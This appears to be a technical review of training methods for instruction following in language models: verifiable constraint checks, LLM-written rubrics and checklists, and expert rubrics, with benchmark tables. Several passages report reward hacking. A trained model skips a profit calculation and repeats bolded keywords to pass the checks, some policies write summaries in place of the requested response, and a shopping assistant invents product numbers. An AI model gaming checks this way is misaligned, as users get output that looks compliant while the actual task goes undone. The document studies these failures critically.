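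Some constraints conflict with the request they accompany. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may use no word more than once. A useful recipe needs to repeat words such as "the" and "add", so a model must either break the rule or write a worse recipe. Many models prioritize the quality of the recipe, but after training with checking programs, models tend to prioritize following the rule.

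The trained model can also abandon a task even when the constraints leave it feasible. One prompt concerns a shop that sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest profit. The response must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The profit after a cut of x yuan is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6. The model's response contains no calculation and repeats the five keywords in bold over and over.

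That response resembles E in the kettle example. Repeating five highlighted words satisfies the keyword and highlighting checks almost immediately, and it satisfies the word-count check when the list is long enough. A correct solution in 900 words would receive a lower reward.

The effect extends beyond odd prompts. In AlpacaEval, a judging model compares responses to ordinary requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the scores are corrected for response length.

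| Test | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | The same, after GRPO on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 68.7% | 68.9% |

The model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, though the paper calls the harm slight. Its mathematics and reasoning barely changed, so it had kept most of its abilities but become worse at writing answers the judge prefers.

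Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, showing it the prompts without their constraints. It rated the model higher before GRPO than after. This result is harder to interpret than the AlpacaEval score because a model that follows more constraints will lose points even when it serves the user well. For example, a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will look bad to a judge that can't see the rule. AlpacaEval's requests reflect ordinary use, so the drop there is better evidence of real harm.

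Released models also differed in this respect. Among the four that the researchers examined, IFBench accuracy correlated most positively with the judge's ratings for Tülu 3 70B and most negatively for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers infer that Qwen tends to prioritize the constraint.

Some of the training data may encourage this priority. Three of the 29 IFTrain types tell the model to copy the request or an instruction and *not* to carry it out, so ignoring the task is correct in those cases. A model that is often rewarded for this could plausibly also ignore the task when the user wants an answer, although the researchers did not test this.

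### A combined reward

To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model like InstructGPT's. It gives each response a score S, and the final reward depends on both S and V, the result of the constraint checks.

| Constraint checks | Reward model | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| V above 0 | S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0 | S at 7 or below | V − 0.5 |
| V at 0 or below | any | V |

They chose 7 because it was roughly the average score. In the kettle example, suppose the reward model gives E a low score and the three real notices high scores.

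| Response | V | Final reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, two words and a divider | 3 | 2.5 | +1.34 | +0.55 |
| F, a notice meeting two constraints | 2 | 3 | +0.45 | +0.99 |
| G, a notice meeting one | 1 | 2 | −0.45 | +0.11 |
| H, a notice meeting none | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.65 |

F now ranks first, but training still makes E more probable. A good answer scores 1.5 points more than a bad one that passes the same checks, so quality can make up for one missed constraint but not two. On prompts with five or six constraints, an empty response that meets them all will still outscore a good one that misses two. The bonus deliberately goes only to responses that satisfy at least one constraint, so H gets no credit for being a clear notice.

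The trained model regained most of its general quality and lost most of its new skill.

| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| GRPO, constraint checks only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| GRPO, combined reward | 86.1% | about 30% | 31.6% |

The combined reward recovered about 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval, but kept about 45% of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The researchers consider this a good balance, but that depends on what the developer wants. A model that fills in forms for other software may need exact formats more than pleasant prose. The comparison may also be unfair to the combined reward, which the researchers evaluated after 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt instead of 16.

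Lambert and colleagues had advised against adding reward-model scores to verifiable rewards because doing so made the results noisier. They tested this on school mathematics, using the raw score. A reward model adds little once a mathematics answer is known to be correct, but a response that satisfies every constraint may still fail to answer the question. The fixed bonus also limits how much a policy can gain by raising its reward-model score.

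### Longer training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI also used these methods in Olmo 3, a family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the SFT data for the 7B reasoning model included about 359,000 prompts for precise instruction following, roughly 16% of the total. The prompts used verifiable constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues, and the developers kept only responses that passed the checks. They then trained the model with DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks that included mathematics and code.

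After releasing the 32B model, the developers continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B after SFT | 83.9% | 37.0% | 69.1% |
| 32B after DPO | 80.6% | 34.4% | 78.6% |
| 32B after 750 steps (Olmo 3) | 89.0% | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| 32B after 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) | 93.8% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
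| 7B after SFT | 77.9% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| 7B after DPO | 75.9% | 28.3% | 50.6% |
| 7B after reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 41.6% | 52.1% |

For the 32B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points and lowered the scores on both constraint tests. Reinforcement learning then reversed all three changes. Olmo 3.1 follows constraints far better than the SFT model did, but its AlpacaEval score is back at the SFT model's level. The longer run also improved mathematics, so the developers had good reasons to release the resulting model.

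The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the 7B model gained 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and 13 on IFBench during reinforcement learning. It's hard to say why the two sizes had different results, because they differ in more than length of training and the training mixture contained many tasks besides constraints. The 7B model's AlpacaEval score might also have fallen in a longer run.

Olmo 3's comparisons also confirm that IFEval scores no longer separate models well. Among the smaller models, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 86.0% on IFEval, Qwen 3 8B 87.4% and Olmo 3 7B 88.2%. Their IFBench scores were in the same order but further apart, at 34.6%, 37.1% and 41.6%.

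### The newest IFBench scores

Leading models have since improved greatly on IFBench, where most scored below 50% in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a regularly updated comparison by a company that tests AI models, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. According to labindex, the company runs 294 of the 300 prompts, so its scores may differ slightly from those in the original paper, but six missing prompts are far too few to explain the rise.

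The rise has at least two possible causes. Newer models reason more and are better at most things, which should help them count words and plan sentences. Developers can also train on IFBench's constraints, because Pyatkin and colleagues published all 58 types and the code that checks them. Holding back the user requests does little to prevent this, since a developer can attach the published constraints to any request. IFEval's scores became hard to interpret in the same way. Only a test with constraints that developers haven't seen could show how much of the improvement is general.

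## 2025 to early 2026: rewards from rubrics that models write

A program can't check whether a kettle notice blames the customer, so a reward that depends only on programs leaves out much of what people ask for. In 2025 researchers began to reward constraints that programs can't check, by having language models write criteria for each training prompt and an LLM judge grade the responses.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had already done something similar with a narrower set of responses. They scored a model's refusals against short written propositions, for example that the refusal does not lecture the user. Chen and colleagues class these propositions as atomic criteria. A developer can reuse such a proposition for many refusals, but the methods of 2025 needed new criteria for every prompt, because the rubric for a kettle notice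 does not help in grading medical advice.

### Programs for form and a reasoning model for the rest

*VerIF* uses programs to check length, format and keywords. It uses QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, to check all other constraints. The researchers first compared several verifiers on pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better than the other.

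| Verifier | Correct on form | Correct on content and style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the scores far below 50% probably mean that a verifier often gave both responses the same verdict and that the test counted these ties as errors.

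To build the training set, the researchers wrote constraints that existing responses already met, as Qi and colleagues had done. A language model then wrote a program to check each constraint on form, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read the programs. The set has about 22,000 prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need the judge to check them.

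The programs together return 1 only if the response meets every constraint on form. The judge reads all the other constraints at once and returns 1 only if the response meets them all. The reward is the average of the two. Kettle notice A earns 1. B has the right form but threatens the customer, so it earns 0.5. D also earns 0.5, because it apologizes well but has four bullet points. If the judge checks the deadline, C earns 0.5 too, even though it breaks two constraints. For these four notices, GRPO gives the same advantages as under the all-or-nothing reward. The advantages can differ only when a response fails both the programs' check and the judge's, and so earns 0.

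The researchers applied GRPO to the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. The released Tülu 3 was trained from the same checkpoint, first with DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs and then with reinforcement learning that used programs to compute rewards.

| Test | Tülu 3 after SFT | The same, after VerIF | Released Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 68.4% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| Multi-IF (several turns and languages), third turn | 40.3% | 54.0% | 51.2% |
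| SysBench (standing instructions from a developer) | 33.2% | 54.7% | 48.9% |
| FollowBench, criterion pass rate | 62.0% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| CFBench (many constraint types) | 32.0% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 7.9% | 22.0% | 39.9% |

The gains on Multi-IF are notable because the training set has only single requests in English. Comparing AlpacaEval scores with Pyatkin and colleagues' model doesn't show that adding a judge protects the general quality of answers, because the two models started from very different scores. Theirs, trained with rewards from programs alone, fell from 33.5% to about 22%, while this one rose from 7.9% to about the same level.

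| Verifier during training | IFEval, strict | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 42.0% |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7% | 41.0% |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9% | 38.0% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 32.0% |

When only programs checked the constraints, the model improved on IFEval but not on CFBench. Having QwQ-32B check every constraint lowered the IFEval score by less than 3 points, while replacing QwQ-32B with a larger model that doesn't reason lowered it by more than 7. The researchers suggest that checking several constraints in a single pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

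Because of QwQ-32B's reasoning, grading took about 180 seconds per batch even on eight GPUs, or roughly 80% of each training step. The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller model ran on one GPU and took about 120 seconds per batch, and the policy it helped train scored 80.0% on IFEval.

### Checklists of the ways a response can fail

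Real users seldom list everything that a good answer needs. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model work out the missing criteria for 130,000 requests from WildChat. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although it trains with DPO. It has five steps:

1. Four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters answer the request, so the answers vary in quality.
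2. Qwen2.5-72B reads the request and the answers, and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail. It gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses.
4. Qwen2.5-72B scores each response from 0 to 100 on each question. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average. If the model is confident that a program can check the question exactly, it writes one, and the program's verdict (0 or 100) counts for half of the score.
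5. The weighted average over all questions decides which response is better. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and trains on those.

Suppose a kettle notice has 130 words and the limit is 120, so the program gives it 0. The judge, which can't count words reliably, might give it 70, and the notice would then score 35 on that question.

The sample answers in the first two steps help expose faults that the request alone might not suggest. When Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred the one based on sample answers 56% of the time and the one based on the request alone 38% of the time. On FollowBench, the policy trained with sample-based checklists had a task pass rate of 75.3%, compared with 72.8% for the policy trained with request-only checklists. The choice of checklist made no difference on InFoBench.

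### A criterion for every checklist

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the kettle request, it might have written "This notice apologizes for the leak, lists three steps and gives the refund deadline of 30 June." A judge that checks only for an apology and a deadline could accept this text, even though the shop couldn't use it as a notice to customers.

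Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. The failure resembles response E, which satisfied three programs with two words and a divider. In both cases the criteria were written on the assumption that the response would attempt the task, so attempting it earned no extra reward.

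### What the checklist added

| Further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, task pass rate | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| SFT on Qwen2.5-72B's answers | 64.1% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 38.1% |
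| DPO, one overall score from the judge | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 33.4% |
| DPO, checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 37.1% |

Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, has a model compare responses to general requests with those of a reference model.

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the same judge scored the responses 25 times in both cases and only the checklist differed. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. In one example that suggests why, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages, but with the checklist it gave them 95.2 and 0.

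InFoBench and FollowBench also use lists of separate criteria and an LLM judge, so the training closely resembles these tests. On IFEval, where programs grade the responses, the strict score rose by only 0.1 points and the loose score by 2.3. RLCF was also less useful for a model that could not yet follow instructions. From the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it reached a FollowBench task pass rate of 51.7%, while plain SFT on WildChat conversations reached 55.8%.

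The judging took 92 hours on eight GPUs with 25 scores per question. Using five scores cut this to 40 hours and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistent results on FollowBench.

### Why a less accurate judge can train a better policy

Viswanathan and colleagues also measured how often each judge picked the better of two responses in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The reward models were much more accurate than the other judges in most categories.

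| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Checklist | 90.0% | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |

Skywork also beat the checklist, with 89.9% on hard chat, 93.0% on safety and 98.1% on reasoning. Yet policies trained with either reward model followed constraints less well than policies trained with the checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues note that earlier studies had also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. They did not test why, but several explanations are plausible.

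Part of the accuracy gap is on safety, which checklists taken from users' requests rarely cover and none of the five policy tests measures. The judge must also decide every pair in RewardBench, whereas RLCF discards 60% of its pairs. A judge that is often wrong about close calls can still be right about most of the pairs RLCF keeps.

The kind of error a judge makes also matters. Suppose one judge is right about 95% of pairs but always errs in favor of the longer response, while another is right about 85% and errs at random. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the second judge's errors largely cancel out, but the first judge's errors consistently train the policy to write longer responses.

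A reward model may also give very different scores to responses that a user would consider equally good. When a user asked for a sentence with the word "dense", Skywork gave two correct sentences scores of 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Training with DPO on Skywork's scores would teach the policy a preference with no basis in the request. The checklist judge's scores are so close that RLCF's filter would probably drop the pair.

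Which policy is better also depends on the test, since Skywork's policy scored higher than RLCF's on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The results support the narrower conclusion that training with a checklist improves constraint following more than the checklist's accuracy on RewardBench suggests.

### One verdict per criterion or one overall score

RLCF uses its scores only to sort pairs, but Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores directly as rewards in GRPO. They trained on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions and compared two ways of computing the scores. Explicit aggregation takes the usual weighted average of separate verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge uses the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", to give the response one score from 1 to 10.

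Ordinary RLVR is explicit aggregation with a single criterion, so a developer can use the same training setup for mathematics and advice. Implicit aggregation is less transparent but more flexible. For example, kettle notice B scored 0.74 with the earlier weights, but a judge given the whole rubric could score it 3 out of 10 because threats defeat the purpose of the notice.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that scored responses without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

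HealthBench has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade responses in both training and the test, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning which responses GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond questions have known correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy answers more accurately.

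### What a reference answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to test how much a rubric's source matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of its conversations and held out another 1,000 for testing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| GRPO, overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
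| GRPO, rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| GRPO, rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points without a rubric and by 3.9 with one. The rubric written without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the judge that had a reference but no rubric, so the paper's claim that even the weakest rubric was significantly better is too strong. When the model had a reference, its rubrics were about as useful as the clinicians', though later projects still paid experts to write rubrics.

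In one of the medical questions, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The rubric therefore includes an essential criterion that the response recommends about 150, which a judge with no medical knowledge can check. Without the reference, the rubric might require only "a safe dose", and the judge would have to know what is safe. However, any mistake in the reference becomes part of the reward.

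Other features of the rubric mattered less. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. But removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about typical mistakes (pitfalls) left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes will occur. The wording of the pitfalls may also have led to judging errors. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall criterion is that the response "does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. This is a fault, but the scoring method counts meeting a pitfall criterion as good.

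Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful, though unevenly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

### Hard rules and principles from a pair of responses

Many data sets have no reference answers but record which of two responses people or models preferred. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used such pairs to write rubrics. In one example, a user asks for the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative form. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you."

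A language model first extracts hard rules, which are requirements stated in the request. This request has only one, to put the sentence in the negative form, and both responses arguably meet it. The model then identifies what makes the preferred response better and writes this as principles. Here, the principles are that the response should preserve the original meaning while negating it, and should keep the sentence's structure.

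Next, a model compares the two responses again using only the rubric. If it picks the rejected response, the method discards the rubric, since the criteria evidently don't explain the preference. But the filter can't correct a bad preference. If people preferred a response for its length, a principle that favors detail would pass.

Liu and colleagues forbid the principles from mentioning specific facts, so that each principle applies to other subjects. A rubric for the bicarbonate question, for example, could not mention the dose of 150 unless the request did. The judge must therefore supply more of the knowledge, which may explain why training it helped so much. Liu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write rubrics and another to apply them. The pair averaged 70.1% on tests of choosing the better response, while the same model without this training averaged 57.7%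 when it did both jobs.

They then used the trained pair as the judge for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Viswanathan and colleagues had used.

| Test | No further training | RLCF | OpenRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four measures | 77.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| InFoBench | 78.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| IFBench | 28.2% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 36.2% | 47.0% |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 36.2% | 37.1% | 41.3% |

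The differences on the constraint tests are small, and the 2-point difference on IFBench could be due to chance. The lead over RLCF on AlpacaEval is clearer, but it shrinks from 10.8 points to 4.2 after correcting for length, so some of it came from longer answers.

Again, the more accurate judge did not produce the better policy. On RewardBench, the OpenRubrics judge scored below RLCF's on both chat (88.2% to 90.0%) and hard chat (74.1% to 80.7%), yet the policy trained with it did as well or better on most tests.

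### One rubric to select examples and to reward

A rubric can also filter training examples, as programs did in AutoIF. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of rubrics both to filter examples and to provide rewards. The set covers about 110,000 prompts in science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following, and the instruction-following prompts come from IFTrain.

Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write candidate rubrics for each prompt, using a sample response as a guide. A model merges the candidates and removes duplicates. It then identifies what makes two of the best responses exceptional and adds criteria for those qualities. For example, if the rubric already requires code to be correct, the model might add a criterion that the code also handle unusual inputs efficiently.

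If every response in a group earns full marks, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The harder criteria make this less likely. Even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models Li and colleagues trained, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics.

For SFT, GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt, and Li and colleagues kept the one with the highest rubric score if that score was above 0.6. This produced 30,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, they used the weighted share of criteria met as the reward and trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

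| Qwen3-14B | HealthBench | IFEval | IFBench | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 49.5 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| SFT on filtered examples | 44.4 | 80.0 | 21.4 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 85.0 | 37.1 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 92.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 74.4 |
| Official version, without thinking | 46.7 | 85.6 | 28.2 | 51.1 | 21.0 |

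The rubrics contributed more as a reward than as a filter. In a separate experiment, SFT on a single candidate response per prompt gave a HealthBench score of 43.6, and choosing the best of 12 candidates raised it only to 48.8. Most of the gain from SFT therefore came from imitating good answers rather than from selecting the best ones. SFT was a useful first stage, since it added 14 points to the final IFBench score.

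The HealthBench score of 69.3 is above the 67.2 that Li and colleagues list for GPT-5. But they ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five subjects, so the row combines results from five specialist models, none of which has been shown to match GPT-5 across subjects.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, left the questions unchanged, and trained the same base model on each version. With the new rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Newer models wrote the new rubrics, so the gain comes from both a better method and better models. The method's own contribution looks smaller, since rubrics requested directly from GPT-5.1 gave 60.9 on the full medical set, compared with 66.2 for the complete procedure.

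Here, criteria that subtract points for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. This result and the results for pitfalls in the earlier medical experiment support stating each criterion as something the response should do.

### Vague requests and vague rubrics

All these methods keep the request as it is and try to write better criteria for it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUBRIC* that some requests can't have a good rubric. For example, "explain machine learning" has too many acceptable answers for any list to cover, so a rubric writer falls back on criteria such as "the explanation is clear".

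A model that makes the request narrower can cause a worse problem by asking about something that doesn't exist, such as a national glossary's definition of machine learning. The right response is then to say that the glossary doesn't exist, so the rubric ends up testing whether the policy refuses to answer.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting from the answer. Four strong models respond to the original request, and a model extracts key points from their responses. It then picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario that a person could resolve only by reasoning to them. For example, "Explain machine learning" could become a request for the likely reason, in two or three sentences, that a shop's software predicts last year's kettle returns perfectly but fails on this month's. The key point is that the software has memorized the old data.

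A model writes the rubric by comparing a strong model's response with the policy's and turning what the policy missed into criteria. Zhang and colleagues want each criterion to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. "Explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding" meets this standard, but "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. The method keeps only prompts on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. General criteria on safety, factuality and format supply 30% of the reward.

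They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 8,000 rewritten requests.

| Further training | IFEval | AdvancedIF, criterion pass rate | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Average of three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 56.4 |
| Constraints that programs check | 89.4 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Rubrics, original requests | 80.4 | 81.2 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Rubrics, rewritten requests | 82.3 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 |

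Rubric training with the original requests left the policy with a lower Arena-Hard score than no training. Rewriting the requests added nearly 8 points. It made no difference on MultiChallenge, where both rubric-trained policies scored 44.5. The three reasoning tests, on law, ethics and stories, were outside the training data, but each of their results comes from a single run.

RLCF improved Arena-Hard scores with users' original requests, so vague requests don't always make training fail. This may be because RLCF trains only on pairs of responses that differ clearly on at least one question, and vague criteria rarely produce such pairs. Standard GRPO uses every response, including those the judge can barely tell apart.

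The IFEval column shows the same trade-off that Pyatkin and colleagues found. Programs raised the IFEval score but lowered the quality of general answers, while rubrics on rewritten requests lowered the score and improved general answers. A developer who wants a high IFEval score and good general answers probably needs both kinds of constraint in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a shopping assistant. Criteria written for each request made the assistant more helpful, but it began to recommend the same product twice and to invent product numbers. Adding general criteria like the one in RLCF largely stopped both problems, with little change in helpfulness.

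### Use in released models

Developers of released models have also adopted rubrics. Li and colleagues cite the technical reports on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two large Chinese models, as examples of work that breaks quality down into explicit criteria. They also tested three smaller models whose developers had used rubrics.

| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 58.8 | 75.3 | 83.6 |
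| Rubicon-preview-30B | 50.4 | 74.9 | 82.9 |
| DR-Tulu-8B | 50.2 | 74.3 | 30.1 |

ResearchQA tests answers to scholarly questions. DR-Tulu-8B nearly matches the larger models on it but follows the instructions in fewer than a third of IFEval's prompts. Evidently, a model that does well on rubrics about an answer's content may still fail to keep to a word limit.

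## Late 2025 to 2026: rubrics written by experts

In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training the policy with rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as training it with rubrics from clinicians. Most requests have no reference answer, and a model that sees only the request may miss what the user wants, so Meta in late 2025 and Surge AI in 2026 built collections in which people wrote both the requests and the rubrics. Surge AI supplied the writers for both collections, which matters when comparing them.

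### AdvancedIF: 1,645 dialogues

*AdvancedIF* introduces a test of that name and a training method called rubric-based instruction-following learning (RIFL). The test has three categories.

| Category | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria | What the model must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | at least six requirements in one request |
| Carried context | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | requirements and facts from earlier in the conversation |
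| System prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | standing instructions from a developer |

Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, so the rubric is less likely to be based on a misreading of the request. Other people then reviewed the rubric. Each rubric has up to 20 criteria and covers only the reply to the last message. In one conversation, the user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, then asks for songs the model hasn't suggested yet. The last reply must satisfy all of these constraints.

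Meta kept only prompts on which a model's final reply broke an instruction, so scores are probably lower than on ordinary requests. OpenAI's o3-mini grades each reply on every criterion, and a reply passes only if it meets them all.

| Model | Thinking | Complex instructions | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | full | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| | minimal | 81.3% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
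| Gemini 3 Pro | full | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| | minimal | 80.3% | 67.2% | 60.7% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | full | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| | minimal | 67.2% | 60.7% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | full | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| | minimal | 66.9% | 54.9% | 52.9% | 58.2% |

For three of the four models, extra thinking helped most with single requests. Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, but its result with minimal thinking is uncertain. The November 2025 preprint of *AdvancedIF* reported an average of 74.5%, almost the same as with full thinking, but the final version reports 69.4%.

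Rubric length explains only some of the differences between categories. If criteria were independent, GPT-5's scores with full thinking would mean that it met roughly 98% of individual criteria for complex instructions, 95% for carried context and 97% for system prompts. Carried context has the shortest rubrics, so its criteria must be harder to meet. The low scores on system prompts are due more to the number of criteria.

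### RIFL: a trained rubric writer and a trained verifier

Writing a rubric by hand for every training prompt would be slow and expensive, so Meta's researchers used human examples to train two models, one to write rubrics and one to apply them. Both started from Llama 4 Maverick, which was also the policy model.

The rubric writer learned by SFT from between 20,000 and 30,000 prompts with human rubrics, then wrote rubrics for about 10,000 new prompts. To test it, the researchers had a language model match its criteria with those people had written for other prompts. Precision is the share of the model's criteria that people also wrote, recall is the share of people's criteria that the model found, and

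F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If experts write four criteria for the kettle notice and the rubric writer produces five, three of which match, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Training raised the rubric writer's F1 from 0.639 to 0.790.

To train the verifier, annotators graded responses criterion by criterion and gave a reason for each verdict. Training began with SFT on about 5,000 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. The reward was the share of the verifier's verdicts that matched the annotators'.

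| Verifier | F1, whole prompts | Accuracy, single criteria | F1, criteria met | F1, criteria not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.515 | 84.6% | 0.909 | 0.506 |
| The same, after SFT | 0.656 | 83.6% | 0.900 | 0.535 |
| The same, after SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 84.8% | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 | 86.4% | 0.916 | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.740 | 87.6% | 0.923 | 0.685 |

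The verifier gets credit for a whole prompt only if it judges every criterion correctly. Training barely changed its overall accuracy on single criteria, but made it better at identifying criteria that a response fails. This is valuable because when a verifier misses a failure, reinforcement learning rewards it. The trained verifier is still worse than o3-mini on single criteria, but it can do better on whole prompts if its errors are concentrated in fewer prompts.

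RIFL then trained the policy with the all-or-nothing reward.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | The same, after RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompt | 42.4% | 51.5% |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4% | 58.1% |
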